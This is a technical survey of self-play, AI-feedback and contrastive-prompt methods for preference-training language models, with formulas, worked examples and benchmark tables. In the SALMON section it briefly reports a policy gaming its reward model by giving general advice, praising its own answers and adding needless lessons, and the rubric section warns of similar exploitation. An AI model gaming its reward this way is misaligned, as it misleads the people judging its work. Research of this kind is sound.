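Suppose the second copy writes "Rinse it in hot water and scrub hard," as B′. The rejected answer reads: "Blot it, don't rub. Rinse it in hot water and scrub hard, wait ten minutes and wash cold. Keep it out of the dryer until the stain has gone." Both answers begin with A, so A's probability cancels out of the DPO loss and the model learns only from the text after A. At the real setting of 256 tokens, or nearly 200 words, B would run to the end of an answer this short, leaving C empty.

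The second copy could also have written "Cover it with salt, then rinse with cold water." That is reasonable advice too, but SAPO would still mark it as rejected because it doesn't check whether B′ is worse than B.

**ORPO.** Odds ratio preference optimisation, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, combines SFT and preference training in one loss and needs no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

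$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, and $\lambda$ weights the comparison term. Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.5, though real answers get far lower probabilities. The odds are then 1.5 and 1, and the comparison term is −log 0.6, or 0.51. Yin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05, so the comparison adds only 0.026 to an SFT loss of 0.51, and ORPO mostly trains the model to imitate the examples.

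### What SAPO achieved

Yin and colleagues trained on Distilabel-Capybara, a set of 7,600 dialogues in which the assistant's last message counts as the answer. Various language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4-Turbo's assessments were used to sort them into chosen and rejected. SAPO discards the rejected answers but keeps the chosen ones, so its training data already reflects a stronger model's judgement.

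The comparison covers two models and two losses. "Paired data" means ordinary ORPO or DPO with the dataset's own rejected answers. AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Loss and model | Method | Leaderboard average | IFEval | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO, Llama-3-8B | Paired data | 66.57 | 49.69 | 7.37 | 9.65 |
| | SPIN | 65.24 | 48.34 | 6.96 | 14.85 |
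| | SAPO | 67.36 | 50.39 | 7.45 | 9.72 |
| ORPO, Mistral-7B | Paired data | 64.23 | 57.78 | 7.17 | 13.63 |
| | SPIN | 59.51 | 44.68 | 6.84 | 12.55 |
| | SAPO | 65.07 | 57.60 | 7.15 | 15.56 |
| DPO, Llama-3-8B | Paired data | 63.26 | 45.50 | 7.04 | 8.94 |
| | SPIN | 64.38 | 45.90 | 7.32 | 10.35 |
| | SAPO | 65.21 | 48.28 | 7.38 | 9.73 |
| DPO, Mistral-7B | Paired data | 63.63 | 35.33 | 7.18 | 5.41 |
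| | SPIN | 64.57 | 38.65 | 7.00 | 4.15 |
| | SAPO | 64.68 | 44.60 | 7.38 | 11.20 |

SAPO beats SPIN everywhere except on AlpacaEval with Llama, where it scores lower with both loss functions (9.72 against 14.85 with ORPO). Yin and colleagues argue that AlpacaEval consists mainly of single questions while their training data were longer conversations, and they recommend MT-Bench instead. That difference may explain low scores in general, but it can't explain why SAPO scored lower than SPIN, which trained on the same conversations. Compared with training on paired data, SAPO scores slightly lower on IFEval and MT-Bench when Mistral is trained with ORPO, and higher in every other comparison.

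Some of these leads are less impressive because SPIN with ORPO on Mistral was a weak baseline. It scored below the base model it started from, which averages 60.84 on the leaderboard. The experiments also lack a run with SFT alone on the chosen answers. Plain SFT might account for much of the improvement over the base model, since the ORPO runs start from base models and the loss is mostly imitation.

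Yin and colleagues report an incorrect average of 63.95 for the fine-tuned Llama model that the DPO runs start from; its six scores average 62.12. Compared with the correct average, DPO on paired data improved the model by 1.1 points, and SAPO improved it by 3.1 points rather than 1.3. The printed figure makes DPO appear to have harmed the model.

The paper also tests what each part of SAPO contributes, using ORPO on Llama-3-8B:

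| Variant | Leaderboard average | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPO with the usual settings | 67.36 | 50.39 | 7.45 |
| On-policy: the current model writes the rejected text | 65.97 | 36.73 | 7.49 |
| No segments: the whole answer rewritten | 67.18 | 52.00 | 7.32 |
| 64-token segments | 66.70 | 51.67 | 7.14 |
| 128-token segments | 67.05 | 50.93 | 7.15 |
| Four rejected answers per prompt | 67.20 | 47.50 | 7.24 |
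| Eight rejected answers per prompt | 66.95 | 47.97 | 7.33 |

On-policy sampling sharply cut SAPO's IFEval score, from 50.39 to 36.73. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to the instability of a model that changes while it writes its own training data. However, the MT-Bench score didn't fall, and on-policy data has often worked better with other methods, so this is a finding about SAPO's set-up more than a general rule.

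The segments are harder to justify. Dropping them raised IFEval by 1.6 points to 52.00 and lowered MT-Bench to 7.32. IFEval has 541 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of about two points, so the rise could be chance. The better reason to rewrite a segment may be that it is faster than rewriting a whole answer.

In separate tests with DPO, letting the reference model follow the moving average worked better than freezing it, with an IFEval score of 48.28 instead of 44.34 on Llama. More passes through the data raised IFEval but lowered the leaderboard average. Yin and colleagues chose four passes, where MT-Bench peaked. Because they also report MT-Bench as a main result, that score is probably slightly inflated.

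### Self-Contrast: many rejected answers for each example

SPIN and SAPO reject whatever the model writes, including answers as good as the example. In *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) try to remove those answers before training. After SFT, the model writes 32 or 64 answers to each prompt. An embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, measures how close each answer is to the example. The method discards the closest answers because they may be good, and draws up to 16 rejected answers from the rest. A single round of DPO then trains the model to prefer the example to each rejected answer.

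The reason for using so many rejected answers is that good answers to a prompt tend to resemble each other, while bad ones go wrong in many different ways. If so, most of the noise in training comes from which bad answer happened to be in the pair. Write $\sigma_w^2$ for the variance that chosen answers add to a training update and $\sigma_l^2$ for the variance that rejected answers add. If the two are uncorrelated, one example with $m$ rejected answers has a variance of $\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2/m$, and $n$ ordinary pairs have $(\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2)/n$. When $\sigma_l^2$ is nine times $\sigma_w^2$, one example with nine rejected answers has the same variance as five ordinary pairs, and adding more rejected answers can't reduce the variance below that of ten pairs. This argument is only about noise, and more rejected answers can't make up for a poor example.

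The experiments used Mistral-7B. With UltraChat examples, the MT-Bench score rose from 5.90 after SFT to 6.75 with one rejected answer per prompt and 6.88 with eight. Using sixteen made almost no further difference (6.87). SPIN scored 6.55, though Liu and colleagues ran only its first round. Standard DPO on 16,000 labelled pairs from another dataset scored 6.64 on MT-Bench but did better on the leaderboard tests, averaging 59.7 against 59.2.

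These results conflict with SAPO's, where training with four or eight rejected answers per prompt led to lower scores on IFEval and MT-Bench than training with one. Liu and colleagues found that more rejected answers helped even without the filter, so the filter does not fully explain the conflict. The two studies also differ in their loss functions and data, and neither tested which difference matters.

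As Liu and colleagues kept a smaller share of the answers, fewer good ones remained, but filtering too strictly made the trained model worse. The answers least similar to the example are often off topic, and a model learns little from rejecting obviously bad text. Liu and colleagues kept the least similar 25% on UltraChat and Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt, and the least similar 75% on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with human preference labels.

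The training step is "feedback-free", as the title describes the method, but the Nectar examples were the top-ranked answers and the HH-RLHF examples were the answers that human labellers had chosen. Only the UltraChat experiment used examples that no one had picked by comparison.

### SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization need an outside judge

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term "self-play", but its method, SPPO, uses no example answers. In each round, the model writes several answers to every prompt, and PairRM, the 0.4-billion-parameter model trained on human preference data, estimates how often each answer would beat the others. SPPO is self-play only in the sense that the model's own answers compete with one another.

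SPPO looks for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time on average. The point of this goal is that preferences can be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single score per answer can represent that, so the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit. For each answer, SPPO minimises

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat{P}(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2$$

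where $\hat{P}(y)$ is the estimated win rate and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. An answer that wins 80% of the time has a target log-ratio of $0.3\eta$, and one that wins 20% of the time has a target of $-0.3\eta$. Because each answer has its own target, the loss penalises the outcome that DPO allows, in which the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely.

With 60,000 prompts, SPPO reached a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 28.53% starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct and 38.77% starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As Wu and colleagues stress, they used no supervision from GPT-4 or another stronger language model, but the labels still come from outside the model being trained. A 2026 variant, *S-SPPO*, adjusts the target according to how similar two answers are in meaning, which mainly changes the loss rather than the source of the labels.

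By Wu and colleagues' account, the model in *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) improves by learning from GPT-4, so the method belongs with AI feedback from a stronger model, despite the word "self-improve" in the paper's subtitle. Wu and colleagues, who present the method as a competitor, report that its experiments used GPT-4 to score the answers and added GPT-4's own answers to the training data as a gold standard. They also report that its practical version trains with the ordinary DPO loss.

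### When the model already writes better than the examples

None of the methods that rely on example answers checks whether the examples are better than the answers the model generates. SPIN converges to the examples' distribution whatever their quality, so a model that starts out better than the examples would get worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed examples limit performance, and Yin and colleagues report the same limit for SAPO.

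The example answer doesn't have to be the better one in every pair. Liu and colleagues used an outside reward model to compare models' answers with the examples on HH-RLHF test prompts. It scored the SFT model's answer higher about 40% of the time, so by this measure the same share of pairs would have been mislabelled. A round of SPIN still raised the model's win rate against the examples to 79%, and Self-Contrast with 16 rejected answers raised it to 85%. The trained models had apparently surpassed the examples. One possible reason is the small $\beta$ of 0.1, which can push a model past its examples in the direction that separates them from its own answers. The reward model may also have favoured some surface feature that training exaggerated.

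If the example answers are worse than the generated ones more than half the time, training pushes the model toward worse answers. Filtering out generated answers that are too similar to the example offers little protection, because a much better answer may also be very different from the example, and the filter would keep it as a rejected answer. Training also responds to any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers, including length, layout and stock disclaimers, so it can keep changing the model's style after the difference in quality has gone.

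This problem has grown as models have improved. UltraChat's answers date from 2023, and a recent Instruct model may well write better ones. A blind comparison of 200 examples with the model's own answers would show which are better. The margin of error is seven points, so the examples should win at least 57% of the time before anyone trains on them. Keeping only the prompts where the example wins would be safer, but that requires judging every pair, which these methods were meant to avoid.

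Writing 7,600 example answers, the number SAPO used, would take the team about 1,270 hours at ten minutes each. Getting them from a stronger model is more realistic, but the team would then have to check that those answers are better than its own model's.

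## Judging answers by written principles

With a written principle, nobody has to supply example answers that are better than the model's own. The model writes both answers, and an LLM judge picks the one that fits the principle better. For the wine stain question, a judge using the principle "prefer the answer that gives the reader enough detail to act on" would pick the answer with the steps. The same principle can be used for 10,000 pairs or a million, because the judge applies it to each pair separately.

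### Constitutional AI

Anthropic published the starting point for this work in December 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, instead of dodging them with a stock reply. They called their list of principles a constitution. The first of the two training stages produces example answers:

1. A model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. Asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
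2. The researchers ask the model to point out what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It writes a critique, which notes that breaking in invades the neighbour's privacy and may be a crime.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it now advises against the break-in.
4. The model goes through steps 2 and 3 four times, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen.
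5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The critiques improved the revisions of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. Even the 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its original answers.

The second stage produces preference pairs. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate pretrained model judges them. The judge receives the conversation, the answers marked (A) and (B), and one principle from another set of sixteen. Under one of these principles, the judge considers which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers use the probabilities the judge gives to (A) and (B) as the label.

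Such a label can be a fraction. If $p$ is the judge's probability for A, and $\Delta = r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)$ is the difference between the two rewards, the reward model minimises

$$-\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. A label of 0.6 asks for a reward difference of 0.41, and a label of 0.99 asks for 4.6. This became a problem when Bai and colleagues had the judge reason step by step first. The reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the trained model's responses became more extreme. Forcing all labels into the range from 0.4 to 0.6 worked better.

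The AI judge labeled all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons used to train the reward model, and human workers labeled all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, so 43% of the labels were human.

Crowdworkers then compared the finished models, making 8,135 comparisons on harmlessness and 10,274 on helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the constitutional models less harmful than models trained on human labels for both qualities. But Bai and colleagues told these workers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, whereas the workers who provided the earlier harmlessness labels had rewarded evasive answers. The model trained on those labels had therefore learned a different standard from the one in the test, so the result doesn't show that AI labels are better than human labels collected under the same instructions. Written principles still had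 a practical advantage, because Anthropic could state the new standard in a few sentences while its human labels reflected the old one.

### RLAIF: the same training with either kind of label

A fair comparison of human and model labels has to keep everything else the same. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a language model relabel existing collections of human-labelled answer pairs. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and used each reward model to train a policy. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

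The judge was the large version of Google's PaLM 2, and the policy was the smallest version. Google had trained these judges to follow instructions but had not put them through reinforcement learning. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results. Human evaluators then ranked the policies' answers:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
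| AI labels against SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
| AI labels from a judge the size of the policy, against SFT | 68% | no test |
| Direct scoring by a small judge, against SFT | 74% | 66% |

Each figure is the share of comparisons that the first policy won. The differences between training on AI labels and training on human labels are not statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% after SFT alone.

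Lee and colleagues chose the judge's instructions for each task by checking several versions against human labels, so a few thousand human labels per task influenced the result. The effect was probably small, because the judge agreed with people only 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points more often with the best version than with the plainest one. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, AI labels matched human ones only because neither produced a meaningful improvement after correcting for answer length.

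The variant with a small judge is the most relevant to a team that has just one model. On summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 agreed with human labels 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest. Yet the policy trained on the small judge's labels beat SFT 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the largest judge. Many of the small judge's mistakes may have been random and cancelled out over thousands of pairs. The judge and the policy were the same size but different models, since the judge had general instruction training and the policy had trained on Reddit summaries.

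Direct scoring removes the reward model altogether, so no reward model can go out of date as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues had the judge rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training and took the average over its probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. This preserves small differences that a single whole-number rating would lose. In the helpful dialogue experiment, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, and human evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can improve using its own judgements, at least over one period of training with a fixed judge.

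### SELF-ALIGN and SALMON: starting from a base model

Constitutional AI had to start from a model already trained to be helpful with human labels. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to do without such a model in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. Their method, SELF-ALIGN, produced Dromedary from a base model using seed prompts, sixteen principles and five worked examples, which total fewer than 300 lines.

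SELF-ALIGN puts its principles into the prompt instead of using them to compare answers. The prompt also includes worked examples in which an assistant notes which principles apply and then answers. Asked who is president in 2025, for example, the assistant notes the rules on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge, then explains that its knowledge ends in 2021. The base model imitates this pattern on prompts it has generated itself. Sun and colleagues then fine-tune it on the answers, leaving out the principles, examples and notes, so that it behaves this way without the 1,700 tokens of instructions. A last round of fine-tuning lengthens the answers, which were too brief in the first version.

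GPT-4 rated Dromedary above Alpaca and Text-Davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, but below ChatGPT and Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's conversations. On a multiple-choice test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the base model scored 77% and ChatGPT 87%. Dromedary scored 85% before the lengthening step and 83% after it. Sun and colleagues ran no human evaluation and did not test what any single principle contributed. They also found that, even after training on principled answers, Dromedary sometimes broke its principles by inventing information.

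The same group added preference training in *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023). People wrote 31 principles and six worked examples for it. The model compares two of its own answers under each principle separately, and the score is the log-probability of choosing A minus that of choosing B. These scores train a reward model that takes principles as part of its input:

1. For each pair, the researchers draw a few principles at random and turn some of them into their opposites.
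2. The principle with the largest score difference decides the label.
3. The reward model learns to predict that label from the prompt, the answers and the principles.

Suppose the detailed wine stain answer scores 1.2 points higher than the short one on thoroughness and 0.5 points lower on brevity. Thoroughness has the larger difference, so the detailed answer wins. If the researchers replace thoroughness with its opposite, the detailed answer scores 1.2 points lower on that principle and the short answer wins. The reward model therefore has to use the text of the principles, because it can't succeed just by learning what a good answer generally looks like.

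Because of this, the researchers could change the reward during reinforcement learning without collecting new labels. The policy had learned to raise its score by giving general advice instead of a solution, praising its own answer, and adding unnecessary lessons. Sun and colleagues wrote one new principle against each habit and reported that the new principles worked well with the same reward model.

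The resulting model, Dromedary-2, scored 7.37 on MT-Bench. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained from the same 70-billion-parameter base with over 1.4 million human preference labels, scored 6.88. Dromedary-2 scored 6.91 before reinforcement learning, so nearly all of its lead came from that stage. GPT-4 produced all these scores, and Sun and colleagues again left human evaluation to later work.

*SALMON* lists zero preference annotations for Dromedary-2, compared with 1.4 million for Llama-2-Chat. However, Dromedary-2's reward model was first trained on 160,000 human preferences from HH-RLHF and another 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences. The zero refers only to labels collected for the project. *SALMON* therefore shows how flexible a reward model that follows principles can be, but not that such a model can be trained without human labels.

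### Constitutions and specifications in 2026

Large developers now publish much longer texts than these lists. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways, and that broad principles carry over to new situations better than specific rules. Anthropic writes that it uses the document at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to generate conversations, answers that fit the constitution's values and rankings of possible answers, all of which can train later versions. The rankings continue the 2022 method. The other data teach the model the content of the document as well as which of two answers to prefer.

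OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and OpenAI describes its internal role as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. This doesn't establish that a judge applies the Model Spec to pairs of answers. There is more concrete evidence of its use in evaluation, since *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests for how well models follow it.

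Both companies have released their documents under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, so a small team could borrow passages as judging principles. The team would have to choose passages short and specific enough for its judge to apply.

### Rubrics for open-ended tasks

A rubric breaks a principle into a checklist for a particular task or prompt. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rubric rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer. A judge decides whether an answer meets each item, and the reward is the weighted share it meets:

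$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 if the answer meets item $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the item's weight. A rubric for the wine stain question might give three points for recommending cold water, two for warning about the dryer and one for staying under 30 words. The detailed answer is 33 words long, so it misses only the point for length and scores 5/6, or 0.83. The vague one earns only that point and scores 1/6, or 0.17. Raising the weight on length from one to six would put the vague answer ahead, by 6/11 to 5/11. Individual items are easier to judge than which answer is better overall, but someone still has to choose the weights.

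The scores can pick the chosen and rejected answers for DPO, or serve directly as rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Four answers with rubric scores of 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 get values of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. If all four meet the same items, every difference from the mean is zero and their rewards provide no training signal. A useful rubric therefore has items that the current model's answers meet only some of the time.

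Yang and colleagues warn that rubric and judge scores remain proxies for the real goal, and that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. For example, a policy could learn to mention cold water and the dryer in every laundry answer, even when the stain needs a different treatment.

### Jais 2: a frontier model as the judge

*Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026), published in August, describes a simpler method, used to train open Arabic-centred models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi developed the models with the companies Cerebras and Inception. The team rewrote prompts from public preference collections and had its own model answer them. A leading language model then criticised the answers and provided "a preferred response". This produced over 200,000 pairs for DPO, covering conversation, Arabic,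 mathematics and instruction following.

"Provide" could mean that the judge picked the better of several answers or that it wrote one itself. If it wrote the chosen answers, Jais 2 learned from a stronger model's writing as well as its judgement, and the method is closer to SPIN with examples from a stronger model. The team reports that DPO improved instruction following in both languages and raised win rates in a chatbot test, but it doesn't give before-and-after scores in its account of the preference stage. The 8-billion-parameter version averages 72.40% on an Arabic leaderboard, the highest among the open models of up to 13 billion parameters that the team compared. That average reflects the whole training process, including a very large Arabic text collection, so it can't show how much the judge's labels helped.

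The description doesn't name the judge or state what principles it followed. Readers would have to infer from the pairs what counts as a better answer for Jais 2.

### Does the human judgement just move into the text?

A sceptic could say that principles don't replace human judgement, because someone still decides what counts as a good answer and merely writes it down once instead of expressing it thousands of times. Bai and colleagues accept part of this. They think developers can't avoid choosing principles, even if those principles stay hidden, so it is better to state them.

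Written principles are easier to inspect than labels, because anyone can read sixteen principles and object to one, while nobody can read 100,000 labels and summarise what they reward. Principles are also quick to change. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, their model became harsh or added phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and the behaviour seemed to improve, although they did not measure the change. *SALMON*'s three added principles are a similar example of revising the list.

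Written principles can hold only a small part of the judgement. A page of English compresses to a few thousand bits, while 182,831 two-way labels can hold up to 182,831 bits. The principles can't settle that many cases by themselves, so the judge has to settle the rest using what it learned in pretraining. In *Constitutional AI*, changing the number of principles used in the revisions had no significant effect on their harmlessness scores, which also suggests that the scores depended mostly on what the model had already learned about harm.

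The judge's reading matters most when a principle is vague. "Choose the more helpful answer" could favour either wine stain answer, depending on whether the judge reads "helpful" as thorough or quick to read. People who inspect the principle would see nothing wrong with it. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the broader issue as open, asking how closely AI labels match human judgement and how their bias affects the model trained on them.

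The best measurements of wording come from Lee and colleagues, who varied both the instructions and the judge on the summary task:

| Judge and instructions | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Large judge, basic instructions | 76.1% |
| Large judge, detailed instructions | 77.4% |
| Large judge, detailed instructions, reasoning first | 78.0% |
| Large judge, detailed instructions, eight examples | 69.8% |
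| Medium judge | 73.8% |
| Small judge | 62.7% |

More detailed instructions raised agreement by 1.3 points, but on the dialogue tasks they changed it by less than a point, in opposite directions. Replacing the large judge with the small one lowered agreement by more than 15 points, so the choice of judge mattered far more than the wording of the instructions. Some of that drop reflects the small judge's weaker ability and stronger bias towards whichever answer came first, rather than a different reading of the instructions.

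These figures also understate what a change in wording can do. The versions differed only in how much detail they used to describe a good summary. None changed the qualities being judged, for example by replacing thoroughness with brevity. Versions with similar rates of agreement with human labels can also produce different labels. The labels differed from the human ones on 23.9% of pairs with the basic instructions and 22.6% with the detailed ones. The two versions therefore disagreed with each other on somewhere between 1.3% of pairs, if their errors overlapped as much as possible, and 46.5%, if they had no errors in common.

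Researchers can test how much a principle's wording affects a particular judge, without human labels, by having it label the same pairs under two wordings of the principle and counting how many labels change. If many change, the principle is too vague for that judge, and the labels depend on incidental choices of phrasing.

The team with the 8-billion-parameter model would have to write about a page of principles, generate two answers to each of its 10,000 prompts and have a judge compare each pair in both orders. It should first check the judge against 200 pairs its members have labelled, because the evidence from PaLM 2 suggests that a small judge can be good enough but will agree with people much less often than a large one.

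## Producing pairs with opposed prompts

A small model that is poor at comparing two finished answers may still be able to write a better or worse one on request. Methods based on opposed prompts use this ability. They give one model the same question twice, instructing it to answer well the first time and badly the second. The first answer becomes the chosen one and the second the rejected one, so nobody has to compare them. For the wine stain question, "give a helpful response" might produce the answer with the steps, and "give an unhelpful response" the vague one. Training then uses the question without either instruction, so that the model learns to answer well without being told to.

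### RLCD: the instruction supplies the label

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, provided the first clear case. The name stands for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, and the method has four steps:

1. The researchers take a conversation that ends where the assistant should reply, and insert a short description of the reply, such as "giving a helpful response" or "giving an unhelpful response".
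2. They attach the opposite description to the assistant's earlier replies, which strengthens the contrast.
3. A base model continues both versions, and the answer to the positive one becomes the chosen answer.
4. The pairs train a reward model, and PPO trains the policy with it.

The two prompts should differ in the intended quality and as little as possible in anything else. Yang and colleagues found that reducing other differences was often more worthwhile than strengthening the contrast. They wrote sixteen pairs of descriptions for harmlessness, one pair for helpfulness and three for story outlines.

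The policy was always LLaMA-7B, and either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B generated the pairs. The table compares RLCD with the researchers' own version of RLAIF, in which the same model judges two ordinary answers. The two methods' human scores add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie.

| Model writing the pairs | Task | Human score, RLCD | Human score, RLAIF | GPT-4 prefers RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Harmlessness | 5.62 | 3.38 | 84.8% |
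| 7B | Helpfulness | 5.88 | 3.12 | 85.4% |
| 7B | Story outlines | 5.97 | 3.03 | 78.5% |
| 30B | Harmlessness | 4.71 | 4.29 | 60.3% |
| 30B | Helpfulness | 4.51 | 4.49 | 47.8% |
| 30B | Story outlines | 4.76 | 4.24 | 35.9% |

RLCD's large lead at 7B owes much to how badly LLaMA-7B judged. On harmlessness, the reward model trained on LLaMA-7B's judgements agreed with human labels 35.6% of the time and RLCD's reward model 52.4%, where chance is 50%. Yang and colleagues also had the judge relabel RLCD's own pairs. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons, but at 30B the range was 36% to 55%. Opposed prompts therefore help most when the model is a poor judge, and a team with a recent 8-billion-parameter model would probably see a smaller advantage.

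It is less clear how much the rejected answers contribute. In human evaluation at 7B, a baseline that ran SFT on only the positive answers scored almost the same as RLCD on harmlessness (4.49 against 4.51) but clearly lower on helpfulness (3.27 against 5.73). That baseline also lacked reinforcement learning, so the rejected answers may not explain the whole gap.

### DLMA: scoring each pair by its probabilities

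A model sometimes writes a good answer to the bad prompt, and RLCD would still reject it. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, add a check for this. Their method, DLMA, generates pairs as RLCD does and then computes how much more probable each answer is under the positive prompt $p_+$ than under the negative prompt $p_-$:

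$$R(q,a_1,a_2) = \log \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-,q)} - \log \frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-,q)}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_1$ the answer written under the positive prompt and $a_2$ the one written under the negative prompt. With invented numbers for the wine stain answers, the calculation looks like this:

| Log-probability | Detailed answer, $a_1$ | Vague answer, $a_2$ |
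|---|---|---|
| Under the positive prompt | −60 | −24 |
| Under the negative prompt | −68 | −21 |
| Difference | 8 | −3 |

The score is 8 − (−3) = 11. The vague answer is more probable under both prompts because it is shorter, so comparing the raw probabilities of the two answers would have favoured it. Comparing each answer's probability under one prompt with its probability under the other removes most of the effect of length. Some remains because the difference is summed over tokens, so a longer answer can accumulate a larger total.

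DLMA then trains with a version of DPO in which the score sets the margin that the chosen answer should reach:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DLMA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_1 - \rho_2) - \beta_1 R\big)\big]$$

The log-ratios $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ compare the policy with the reference model, as in ordinary DPO. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\beta_1$ to 0.2, and limited $R$ to between −40 and 40. A score of 11 sets a target margin of 2.2, which gives the pair a weight of 0.90 at the start of training, compared with 0.50 in ordinary DPO. A score of −11 would reduce the weight to 0.10. The loss never swaps the labels, so a pair that appears to be in the wrong order still pushes the model in the original direction, but only weakly.

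The researchers started from Llama 2 models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. GPT-4 compared the results on two harmlessness tests and one helpfulness test. The figures are DLMA's wins and losses in per cent, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-Harmless | HH-Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, against RLAIF | 56–8 | 59–21 | 48–14 |
| 13B, against RLAIF | 55–11 | 52–14 | 47–18 |
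| 7B, against RLCD | 43–25 | 41–27 | 39–21 |
| 13B, against RLCD | 43–24 | 49–20 | 41–20 |

A weak judge again hurt RLAIF. When prompted to judge in words which of two self-generated answers was better, Llama 2 agreed with human annotators 56.8% of the time at 7B and 60.6% at 13B. The probability score agreed with them 79.4% and 80.4% of the time, respectively. Even Llama 2 70B reached only 66.2% when judging in words.

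Liu and colleagues also report that DLMA-7B beat models trained on human labels. It won 45% and lost 34% of comparisons with a model trained with DPO on human data, a clear lead. Against a model trained with RLHF on human data, it won 40% and lost 38%, and with about 2,000 test prompts this two-point gap could easily be chance.

The accuracy figures can hide a weakness in the score. Its average is positive whenever the two prompts lead to different answers, whatever the difference is. (Averaged over answers sampled under the positive prompt, the first term is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which can't be negative. The second term is the reverse divergence, averaged over answers sampled under the negative prompt.) The score would rise even if the positive prompt only made the model begin with "Certainly". A high score is mainly evidence of which prompt produced which answer.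 It also contains some information about quality, because GPT-4's preference followed the score even when both answers came from the same prompt. But the opposed prompts mattered more than the score in the 7B experiments. The full method beat a version with ordinary prompts by 53% to 24%, and a version without the score by 30% to 17%.

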